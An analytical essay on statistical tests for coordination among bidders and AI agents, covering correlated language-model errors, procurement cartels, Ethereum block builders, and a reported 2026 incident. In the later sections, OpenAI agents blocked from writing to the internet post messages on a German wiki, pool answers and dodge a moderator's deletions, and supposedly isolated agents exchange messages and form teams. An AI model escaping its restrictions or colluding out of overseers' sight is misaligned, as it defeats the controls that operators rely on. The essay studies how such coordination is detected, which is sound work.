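In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with one-third if the models had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On another with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Sharing a developer raised agreement by only two to seven percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about eight. More accurate models also chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they had different developers and architectures.

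Random choice is too low a baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, often because one option looked right. A majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5%. At least one model was correct on 98.4%.

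A common way to express such overlap is to calculate how many independent models a group is worth. For k models whose errors have an average correlation r, the number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models that evaluated text. By the formula, they are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

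These studies measure mistakes on questions with known answers, and the correlation between different models' mistakes includes the effect of some questions being hard. Xu and colleagues removed the effect of the order's features before comparing bids, so the near-zero correlation between different models' bids doesn't contradict these studies.

### Using the same model as the engine

If the agents run on a language model, the obvious engine baseline is another copy of that model. The analyst gives the copy the same information many times and records how often it takes each action. Given the same input, separate copies should act independently apart from their shared tendencies. *Shared Item-Level Error* supports this. It reports correlations between −0.010 and 0.032 among one model's repeated answers to the same question, after subtracting the model's average answer.

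If the copy bids high with probability a_t in round t, two independent agents on that model with the same prompt and information should match with probability a_t² + (1 − a_t)². This is the match formula with a_t = b_t, and it can replace the constant one-half in a run test. In the example with 59% and 41%, the expected match rate becomes 0.516, so the extra matches no longer look suspicious.

That result is right if the analyst wants to know whether the agents communicated or whether someone set them up to coordinate, because a habit that both agents would show in isolation is not evidence of either. But if the analyst wants to know whether customers face independent competitors, the shared habit is part of the problem, and this baseline treats it as normal. If the engine always opens at 3.00, the baseline assigns a probability of one to two sellers both opening at 3.00. No run of such matches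 would be surprising under that baseline, even if every seller in the market used that model and customers paid too much.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how a baseline can absorb shared habits without the analyst intending it. Jo, Garg and Raghavan reanalysed exam data, including one of the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, and added the difficulty of each question to the null model. Most of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. This could mean that the models were independent and that the same questions were hard for all of them.

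It could also mean that the models were too similar for the method to work. The null model estimates a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the null model will rate the affected questions as hard and treat the joint failure as expected.

Jo and colleagues showed this with programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained 40 random forests, programs of one type that were likely to make similar mistakes. When they used only the random forests to estimate how hard each case was, the programs' errors looked uncorrelated. When they added other types of program, they found that some of the "hard" cases were hard only for random forests, and the correlation appeared. They got the same result when they started with OpenAI's language models and added models from other developers.

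A sufficiently flexible null model can provably explain any pattern of agreement as independent behaviour, so a null model that fits the data better is not always a better baseline.

An analyst can compare the agents with two baselines, one made from isolated copies of their own model and one from a varied set of other models. If two agents' choices match more often than those of the other models but no more often than those of the isolated copies, the shared model is enough to explain the matches. If they match more often than those of the isolated copies too, the analyst should look for contact, common data or similar prompts. The models in both baselines must have the information the agents had, and the isolated copies also need prompts close to the real ones.

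Researchers can also estimate the dependence from data and check the estimate on new cases. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, did this with 174,384 yes-or-no votes by 28 models. They estimated error correlations on half the items and used them to predict the loss from committees' mistakes on the other half. Their predictions explained 96.7% of the variation in loss, compared with 84.0% for predictions that assumed independent errors. For a run test, the correlations should be estimated from agents that are not under suspicion.

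An outsider may not know which agents share a model. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. An analyst who relied on the developers' names would have used a baseline for unrelated models.

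## Tenders and Ethereum auctions where honest bidders look coordinated

In public tenders and Ethereum auctions, bids can look coordinated even when the firms have agreed on nothing. In a public tender, firms bid for a government contract and the lowest price usually wins. Winning one tender changes a firm's costs in the next, so the sequence of winners isn't random even when every bid is honest. On the Ethereum blockchain, companies bid every few seconds to supply the next block of transactions. Many of their bids rise and fall together, sometimes because one company is bidding under several names.

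### Taking turns and holding on

Full order books lead honest firms to take turns winning contracts, and experience helps the last winner win again. Cartels produce both patterns deliberately. *Collusion in Public Procurement* explains that they rotate wins to divide a market over time and protect incumbents to divide it by contract type or place.

Suppose two equally strong firms meet in 100 tenders. The runs of wins depend on how likely the last winner is to win again:

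| Chance that the last winner wins again | Expected number of runs | Typical longest run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (full order books) | 70 | 4 or 5 |
| 0.5 (no effect) | 50 or 51 | 6 or 7 |
| 0.8 (experience) | 21 | 14 |

An analyst who treats each tender as a coin toss expects about 50 runs, with a standard deviation of 5. Seventy runs would look like a rotation scheme and 21 like a pact to protect incumbents, but costs alone produced both. A run of at least 14 wins has about a 1 in 190 chance under the coin-toss model, but is normal for firms that learn from experience.

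Taking the repeat rate from honest firms would prevent these false alarms, but colluding firms may repeat only slightly more often. *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2022) examined auctions for school milk in Ohio from 1980 to 1990. Dairies near Cincinnati had agreed not to undercut the firm that had supplied a district the year before. Incumbents won 86% of the cartel's auctions in an average year, excluding two years when the cartel broke down. They won 81% of the auctions in which no accused dairy took part. At these rates, an incumbent wins five auctions in a row with probability 0.47 under collusion and 0.35 under competition, so such a run is very weak evidence of a cartel.

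### Near ties

Kawai and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing firms that barely won with firms that barely lost. A firm with low costs wins more auctions than its rivals, but it should win only about half of those in which its bid nearly ties the best rival bid.

To see why, write D(b) for the probability that a firm wins with a bid of b. In a near tie, the best rival bid is within a small distance ε of b. The firm wins if the rival's bid is slightly above b and loses if it is slightly below, so

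chance of winning a near tie = (D(b) − D(b + ε)) / (D(b − ε) − D(b + ε))

Suppose a strong firm would win 72% of the time with a bid of 99.5, 70% with 100 and 68% with 100.5. If it bids 100, the lowest rival bid falls within 0.5 of its own 4% of the time, and the firm wins half of these near ties. A weak firm with chances of 12%, 10% and 8% also wins half of its near ties. Narrow winners and narrow losers should therefore have similar order books and be incumbents equally often, even if both characteristics affect costs.

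The argument only works if the chance of winning changes smoothly with the bid. This can fail if firms know each other's costs and can bid for free, because a firm that is sure to lose might still bid just above the winning bid every time. Kawai and colleagues rule this out by assuming that preparing a bid costs something, so a competitive firm won't bid when it expects to lose.

In the Cincinnati cartel's auctions, narrow winners were 38 percentage points more likely to be incumbents than narrow losers. In the comparison auctions, the difference was 7 points, which could easily be chance. The test found a large difference where the overall win rates showed almost none. But the cartel estimate uses only 266 bids, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 73 points.

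Kawai and colleagues also applied the test to 11,207 construction auctions held by 16 Japanese municipalities between 2004 and 2018. Nobody had charged these firms with collusion, though earlier research gave reasons to suspect some of them. Among bids above the municipality's median winning bid, narrow losers had won 0.24 standard deviations more work in the previous 90 days than narrow winners. Among lower bids, where collusion is less likely, the difference was not significant. The second- and third-lowest bidders also had similar amounts of recent work when their bids were close, as one would expect if a cartel cares only about who wins.

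The results for incumbents are less clear. Narrow winners were more likely than narrow losers to be incumbents, by 26 percentage points among the high bids and 32 among the low ones. Either some of the low bids were also collusive or the test detects something other than collusion. Only 4.4% of the auctions had an incumbent.

A rejection means only that firms are responding to past events that don't affect current costs, or that a slightly different rival bid would sharply change a losing firm's future profits, as it would under the threat of a price war.

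Near ties would suit a run test because each bidder's chance of winning is about one half, and estimating it requires no data on costs. If near ties are independent, the chance that incumbents win ten in a row is about 1 in 1,000. Japanese tenders with a secret price ceiling come close to such a test, since the firms bid again when every first bid exceeds the ceiling. *Collusion in Public Procurement* reports that the lowest bidder in the first round was lowest again more than 95% of the time, even when the first bids had almost tied. The second- and third-lowest bidders swapped places about half the time.

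A cartel that knew about the test could avoid near ties by having its chosen winner bid far below the others. The large gap would also be suspicious, because a competitive firm could have charged more and still won.

### A cartel that followed costs

Controlling for costs can also hide a cartel. From 1999 to 2005, road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino met every week to decide who would win each contract. Their written agreement favoured firms with little work in hand and firms close to the site, which are also likely to have the lowest costs. Imhof, Madies and Huber (2026), in *Swimming in Dark Water*, tested whether the bids were independent after controlling for distance and work in hand. The tests often classified the cartel's bids as competitive, although the cartel had raised prices by at least 45%.

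The near-tie test might not have caught this cartel either. Imhof, Karagök and Rutz report in *Screening for Bid-rigging* (2017) that witnesses in Swiss cases, including this one, described winning bids usually 3% to 5% below the next bid. They used that gap to build a screen that needs no cost data.

The screen looks for tenders in which the losing bids are close together and the winning bid is further away. It divides the gap between the two lowest bids by the standard deviation of the losing bids, and flags a tender if the result is above 1 and the coefficient of variation of all the bids is at most 0.06. Bids of 100, 104, 105 and 106 meet both conditions, with values of 4 and 0.025. The 0.06 limit was the average coefficient of variation in an earlier, loosely organised Swiss cartel. In Ticino, the average was 0.03 during the cartel and 0.098 after it collapsed.

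Imhof, Karagök and Rutz applied the screen to 282 road-building tenders from another canton, with no prior information about collusion, and it flagged 80. Of the 138 firms in the data, 17 had bid in at least a tenth of the flagged tenders, and six of these often bid in the same ones. In one region, these six won at least 19 of the 21 flagged tenders, and five of the six won three to five each, which is consistent with taking turns. The Swiss Competition Commission opened an investigation in 2013, found proof in searches of the firms' premises, and sanctioned eight firms in 2016. An appeal was pending when the paper came out.

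The screen did not calculate how likely the sequence of winners was. It plotted the firms' bids in pairs, and the plots show almost no tender in which two firms both bid low. The selection rule partly guaranteed this, because it flagged only tenders in which the winner bid well below the rest. The concentration of flagged tenders in certain regions is better evidence of coordination because the rule didn't require it.

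### Comparing suspects with similar bidders

Another way to avoid modelling firms' costs is to compare suspects with similar firms. Conley and Decarolis (2016), in *Detecting Bidders Groups in Collusive Auctions*, compared each group of suspected firms with many groups of the same size, made up of firms with similar capital, legal qualifications and distance from the work. A suspect group counts as unusual if it is more extreme than nearly all the comparison groups, so the test doesn't assume that honest firms are independent.

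In the Italian auctions that Conley and Decarolis studied, the winner was the firm whose bid came closest to a certain average of the bids. Firms could help a partner win by submitting extreme bids that moved the average. Conley and Decarolis measured how often members of a group entered the same auction and how far removing the group's bids moved the average.

They checked both measures on 276 auctions in Turin, where a court had identified eight cartels with 95 firms in total. One cartel had 19 members, and as many as 16 of them entered the same auction. The comparison firms almost never entered in groups of more than ten. The test based on bids detected six of the eight cartels. It missed one that seldom coordinated its bids and another whose tested members were its usual winners, who bid normally while their partners submitted the extreme bids.

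The comparison groups may also contain undetected cartel members, which makes a real cartel look normal. Requiring firms to have entered more of the same auctions can make this worse, because firms that share dozens of auctions are often in a cartel together, and the analyst then compares one cartel with others. Leaving the known cartel members out of the Turin comparison groups improved detection somewhat.

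### Runs of blocks on Ethereum

Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, a period called a slot. *From Competition to Centralization* (2024) describes the auction that usually decides whose block is added. Companies called builders assemble blocks and submit bids through intermediaries called relays. The proposer, who has the right to add the next block, normally takes the highest bid.

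A builder that wins several slots in a row may be able to profit by manipulating prices, which is a reason to look for long runs. In *Does multi-block MEV exist?*, Stichler (2025) looked for them in about 4.3 million slots from September 2022 to May 2024. The longest run by one builder was 25 slots. For a baseline, Stichler ran 100 simulations that assigned builders to slots at random, weighted by their market shares.

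When Stichler calculated a separate market share for each day, the real record had fewer long runs than the simulations, but it had more with monthly shares or a single share for the whole period. The results differed because market shares changed a great deal. If a builder wins 20% of slots in one month and 60% in the next, an analyst who uses the 40% average puts the chance of winning ten given slots in a row at about 1 in 9,500. The true chance, averaged over the two months, is about 1 in 330.

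Daily shares are the better choice here but, as Stichler acknowledges, a builder's runs also raise its market share. A single run of 25 hardly matters in a day of 7,200 slots. But if a builder dominated for hours, its daily share would rise and make its long runs look normal.

### A floor that more data does not lower

Xu and colleagues studied the bids themselves, using 24 days of data with 77,684 bids by 39 builders in 5,408 slots. As with the language-model bidders, they measured how strongly each pair of builders' residuals were correlated. Among pairs that shared at least 1,000 slots, the alarm threshold would have to be a correlation of 0.91 to flag only 5% of the pairs.

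A longer record would not bring this down much. Xu and colleagues took the 55 pairs with at least 3,000 slots in common and repeated the calculation with different amounts of data. They also shuffled the bids to see what independent bidders would produce:

| Slots used per pair | Threshold that flags 5% of real pairs | Threshold that flags 5% of shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.910 | 0.153 |
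| 300 | 0.902 | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 0.898 | 0.050 |
| 3,000 | 0.893 | 0.028 |

More data reduces the random error in each pair's correlation, which is all the shuffled column contains. It doesn't remove the correlation in pairs that really do bid alike.

One reason is that a single operator may legally run several builders, and one operator in the data runs six. Removing the pairs known to share an operator lowered the threshold to 0.81. Xu and colleagues then removed pairs that bid at nearly the same time, assuming they shared infrastructure, and the threshold fell to 0.50. If some of those pairs were real competitors, 0.50 is too low. Removing five common factors from the bids helped little, since the threshold stayed at about 0.83 and the shuffled threshold rose.

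The correlations of 0.50 to 0.81 are 20 to 32 times what the paper calls the family-wise sampling threshold, the level that at least one pair in the whole search would exceed only 5% of the time if bidders were independent. That ratio assumes a hypothetical record of 20,000 rounds, but the actual record has 5,408 slots. When Xu and colleagues estimated the threshold by shuffling the actual bids, they got 0.088. The correlations are still well above that, at about 6 to 9 times as high.

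Xu and colleagues could identify the operators of only 9 of the 39 builders in the 24-day data, so some of the remaining pairs may share an owner or be colluding. As in Turin, shared ownership or collusion would make the threshold too high for judging honest competitors.

### What the floor does to a run test

If the residuals are jointly normal, correlations of 0.50 and 0.81 correspond to match rates of about 0.67 and 0.80. The following table shows what this means for a run test on 1,000 rounds, assuming that matches are independent from one round to the next:

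| Correlation | Match rate | Typical longest run | Chance of a run of 14 or more | Run needed for a 5% alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 9 | 0.03 | 14 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 14 | 0.68 | 22 |
| 0.81 | 0.80 | 24 | over 0.99 | 37 |

An analyst who assumes a match rate of 0.5 would raise an alarm at 14 matches in a row. Two builders with a correlation of 0.50 would trigger a false alarm 68% of the time, and two with a correlation of 0.81 would almost always do so. In a longer record of 10,000 rounds, the threshold rises to 17 matches, but the chance of a false alarm at a correlation of 0.50 rises to 97%.

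Raising the threshold to 37 would prevent most of these alarms, but it would also miss colluders. Two bidders who coordinated to match 75% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of reaching 37 matches in a row in 1,000 rounds. Xu and colleagues estimate that five builders with correlations at the lower threshold of 0.50 could reduce proposers' revenue by 4.6% by coordinating.

Comparing a pair with its own earlier record could avoid both problems, but only if the record begins before the collusion does. A rise in the match rate could also mean that one company has bought the other.

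### Counting bidders instead

Some pairs of builders in the data had correlations of up to 0.99 and almost never outbid each other for the lead. In each pair, both builders belonged to the same operator. A screen for collusion would flag these pairs first, and Xu and colleagues know of no statistic that distinguishes them from conspirators. They therefore propose that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market.

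They measure this with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares, using each bidder's share of the time in the lead as its market share. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally large bidders that would produce the same concentration:

| How bidders are grouped | Number of groups | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| By bidding identity | 40 | 0.066 | 15.3 |
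| By known operator | 23 | 0.228 | 4.4 |
| By known operator and similar bidding | 20 | 0.278 | 3.6 |

This is useful to a regulator because, whether the similar bidders are one company or a cartel, the market is less competitive than it looks. Most of the change in the index comes from data on who owns which builder, and bids alone are a poor substitute for that data. Grouping builders only by how similarly they bid raised the index by 42% to 143%, depending on the settings. With one strict setting, this method split up one operator's builders and merged two operators that the ownership data lists separately.

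These counts come from a single day, and the ownership data covers only builders that have won a block. Similar bids may come from competitors who respond to the same private information, and counting those competitors as one would make the market look more concentrated than it is.

None of the builders runs on a language model, so the Ethereum thresholds can't be applied to language-model agents. Xu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.053 between agents sharing a model. This is about a tenth of the lower Ethereum threshold, so a screen set at that threshold would miss it.

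## Agents that shared a wiki and a test that misread them

A high correlation between the bids of Ethereum's builders remains ambiguous because outsiders can't read any messages the builders may have exchanged. In mid-2026, thousands of AI agents left their messages on a public website, so an analyst can compare a statistical test for coordination with what the agents wrote.

On 4 September 2026, the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, described the messages in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. The group found about 18,000 posts, most of them on DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI models. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident'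 and need for more transparency* (2026).

The agents were working on timed research tasks, usually with five questions each. In one task they had almost 16 minutes for the first question but very little time for the later ones. OpenAI had blocked them from writing to the internet, but from 24 May they posted lists of useful links on the wiki, and on 16 June their activity jumped. They began to message each other directly, asking for answers and pooling results. When a volunteer moderator started deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. The edits stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from some on 1 and 2 July.

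Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that the researchers recognised the authors as AI agents partly by their superhuman speed. About half had chosen names that suggested a link to OpenAI. Agents' names matter for the statistics because they are the main way to tell agents apart in the log, so an agent that used two names counts as two.

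### A result fixed in advance

Murtuza analysed 13,692 of the edits, by 3,102 named agents, with a permutation test. The test starts from pairs of edits that agents made to the same page within 24 hours. Call a pair mixed if its two edits come from different agents. The test counts the mixed pairs, shuffles the names among the edits, counts again, and repeats this 2,000 times. If the real log has more mixed pairs than almost all the shuffled ones, different agents' edits cluster together more than chance would explain. The p-value is

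p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as extreme as the real log) / (1 + number of shuffles)

The first version of the test gave a misleading p-value of 0.0005 (1/2,001), the smallest that 2,000 shuffles can produce. It looked like strong evidence of coordination, but Murtuza's program had selected the pairs by their real names and kept only the mixed ones. All 2,286,667 candidate pairs were therefore mixed before the test began, and no shuffle could produce a higher share of mixed pairs.

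Four edits are enough to show the fault. Suppose agent A makes the first two edits to a page and agent B the next two, all on one day. The four edits form six pairs, of which four are mixed: 1–3, 1–4, 2–3 and 2–4. The faulty test keeps only these four and then shuffles the names:

| Names on edits 1 to 4 | Mixed pairs among the four preselected | Mixed pairs among all six |
|---|---|---|
| A A B B (the real order) | 4 | 4 |
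| B B A A | 4 | 4 |
| A B A B | 2 | 4 |
| A B B A | 2 | 4 |
| B A B A | 2 | 4 |
| B A A B | 2 | 4 |

With the preselected pairs, the real order scores the maximum of four, while the average shuffle scores only 2.7. But the real order would have scored four whatever the agents had done. If it had been A B A B, the test would have preselected pairs 1–2, 1–4, 2–3 and 3–4 and again found four out of four. Counting all six pairs gives the same result for every order, so these four edits contain no evidence either way.

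In this small example, a third of the shuffles match the real score. A larger log makes the false result look more convincing. With ten such pages, each with its own two agents and shuffled separately, only one shuffle in 59,000 would match the real score on every page.

Murtuza noticed the error because the number of mixed pairs exactly equaled the number of candidates. Preselecting the mixed pairs is an easy mistake to make, since a program that draws a network of links between different agents needs only those pairs. A run test can go wrong in the same way if an analyst discards the days when two sellers moved in opposite directions, perhaps as noise, and is left with an unbroken run of matches.

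### The corrected test

For the corrected test, Murtuza formed the pairs without looking at the names. The main version covers 606 agents with at least five edits each and leaves out eight very busy pages. Of its 27,162 pairs, 24,052 (88.55%) are mixed.

Shuffling the names produced an even higher share of pairs from different agents. If all 606 agents had made the same number of edits, two edits picked at random would come from different agents 99.85% of the time. Only about 40 of the 27,162 pairs would come from a single agent, whereas the real log has 3,110. The two-sided p-value is 0.001, or 2/2,001, which is the value the test gives when none of the 2,000 shuffles is as extreme as the real log. The result is significant, but in the opposite direction from the first one.

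Spreading the same four edits over two pages shows how this happens. Agent A edits one page twice and agent B edits the other twice, so neither of the two pairs is mixed. Both pairs are mixed in four of the six possible shuffles, so the real log has fewer mixed pairs than chance would produce. Murtuza gives a similar explanation, that many agents built up long pages of links, each making several edits in a row.

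The direction was the same however active an agent had to be for inclusion:

| Minimum edits per agent | Pairs | Mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61,784 | 94.37% |
| 3 | 42,362 | 91.96% |
| 5 | 27,162 | 88.55% |
| 10 | 9,306 | 78.70% |

Murtuza attributes the falling share of mixed pairs to prolific agents returning to their own pages. Part of the fall is arithmetic. An agent with only one edit can't form a pair with itself, so all its pairs are mixed and leaving it out lowers the share. The p-value is 0.001 in every row, but that is the lowest value possible here, so the evidence may be stronger in some rows than in others.

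The null model is also easy to reject because shuffling names across the whole log assumes that an agent's name has nothing to do with which page it edits or when. An agent that spends an hour on one question violates this assumption even if it never reads another agent's posts. A better null model would keep each agent's edits together and move the whole session to another time when agents were working on the same topic. The real log could then have more or fewer mixed pairs than expected by chance, depending on whether agents sought each other out.

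### Sessions and conversations

The pair count doesn't show that the agents were working alone. In the four-edit table, A A B B and A B A B have the same number of mixed pairs, although the first looks like two separate sessions and the second like a conversation. Counting runs of edits by the same agent can tell them apart. Suppose two agents make ten edits each to a page in one day:

| Order of the 20 edits | Mixed pairs | Number of runs |
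|---|---|---|
| All of A's, then all of B's | 100 of 190 | 2 |
| A and B alternate | 100 of 190 | 20 |
| Random | 100 of 190 | 11 on average |

The number of runs in a random order has a standard deviation of 2.2, so both of the other orders are about four standard deviations from the average. Their two-sided p-values would be equally small, but too few runs suggest solo sessions, while too many suggest that the agents were replying to each other. A report that gives only the p-value would not show which of these happened. A test that looks only for long runs would flag the solo sessions and miss the conversation, just as it would miss a cartel whose members take turns winning.

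Removing a single edit can join two runs into one, a weakness that pair counts don't share. If agent B makes only one edit, between two by A, a filter for inactive agents turns A B A into A A. Murtuza had a related problem when an early filter removed agents that appeared once to restore a deleted page. The solution was to compute each measure on the full log and filter afterwards. This doesn't help when edits are missing from the log itself. According to collusion.wiki, DseWiki saves edits of more than 64 characters, so a short reply may be missing and two edits by its recipient may look consecutive.

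### Eight pages with most of the pairs

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of edits, so a page with 10 edits in a day produces 45 pairs and a page with 1,000 produces 499,500. When Murtuza put the eight busy pages back, the number of pairs rose from 27,162 to 556,513 and the mixed share from 88.55% to 95.17%. Those eight pages, out of 2,655, supplied about 95% of all pairs. The test then mostly measures activity on a few pages that nearly every agent visited, such as the wiki's front page, which had 2,327 edits by 342 agents.

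Dropping busy pages can also remove important evidence. The agents defaced the front page repeatedly, and the moderator restored it at least nine times, so it was one of the most important pages in the incident. Murtuza first removed it from the whole study, then decided to exclude it only from the analyses that count pairs. Another option is to calculate the mixed share for each page and average the results, which gives a page with 1,000 edits no more weight than one with 10. Similarly, in a market, one product with hourly price changes could dominate a pooled test, and the analyst could test each product separately.

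### Messages that the count could not reveal

The agents' texts clearly show that they communicated. One post reads "R3 confirmed, urgent status request for next cohort", where R3 is the third question of a task. Murtuza classed 4,320 edits, or 31.6%, as communication.

Murtuza first searched for the messages using ordinary words such as "message", "send" and "reply", and found only 33 edits. The number stayed at 33 when Murtuza added 3,175 more edits, including those on the front page, where the Nightingale Collective had found many of the messages it quoted. Murtuza then read a sample of the posts and saw that the agents used their own vocabulary, including words such as "relay" and "cohort", question numbers, and signatures. A new search for these terms found the 4,320 edits. In a sample of 132, every edit contained at least one of the more reliable terms. This is some evidence that the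 search wasn't picking up stray symbols, but it doesn't show how many messages it missed. A word such as "confirmed" could also appear in notes that an agent wrote for itself.

The pair test could hardly have detected this communication. If the agents were about equally active, all but about 40 of the 27,162 pairs would be mixed by chance, so coordination could add at most about 40 more. One agent that edits its own page ten times in a day creates 45 pairs that aren't mixed, which is enough to cancel the largest possible effect. Murtuza acknowledges that the test has limited power with so many agents of similar size.

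The test also doesn't measure what the edits contain. Two agents produce a mixed pair whether they separately add links to a page or exchange a question and an answer. Murtuza also marked each edit that came directly after another agent's edit to the same page within 24 hours. Of these edits, 37% were communication, compared with about 23% of the rest, so timing was only a weak guide to which edits were messages. The 24-hour window is probably part of the reason, because a reply was useless to the agents unless it came within minutes.

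The study's analysis of deletions has a different problem. Murtuza compared activity on each page in the week before and the week after a deletion, using 3,969 deletions. Pages received an average of 0.6 fewer edits in the week after (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰⁷), which Murtuza interprets as deletion discouraging further edits. But nearly all the agents stopped on 22 June, so for any deletion from 16 June onward, the week after includes days when hardly any agent was editing. The moderator may also have deleted pages because they had just been busy. Comparing deleted pages with equally busy pages that were still up on the same dates would separate the effect of deletion from these two factors.

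Text is also limited as evidence because it covers only the places where someone has looked. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that researchers soon found the agents had reached other sites. Two agents with no contact on DseWiki may have exchanged messages elsewhere, so they can't serve as an example of independent behaviour.

### Copies that were not isolated

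An engine baseline made from parallel copies of a model is valid only if the copies can't communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows that isolation can fail. In a separate incident in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents with identical tasks formed teams, and the copies in a baseline would also have identical tasks. If the copies coordinate, the baseline will include that coordination, and similar behavior in the agents under test will look normal. The analyst should check that no copy can write to anything another copy can read. Putting a different random word in each copy's instructions and searching the other copies' output for it would catch some leaks.
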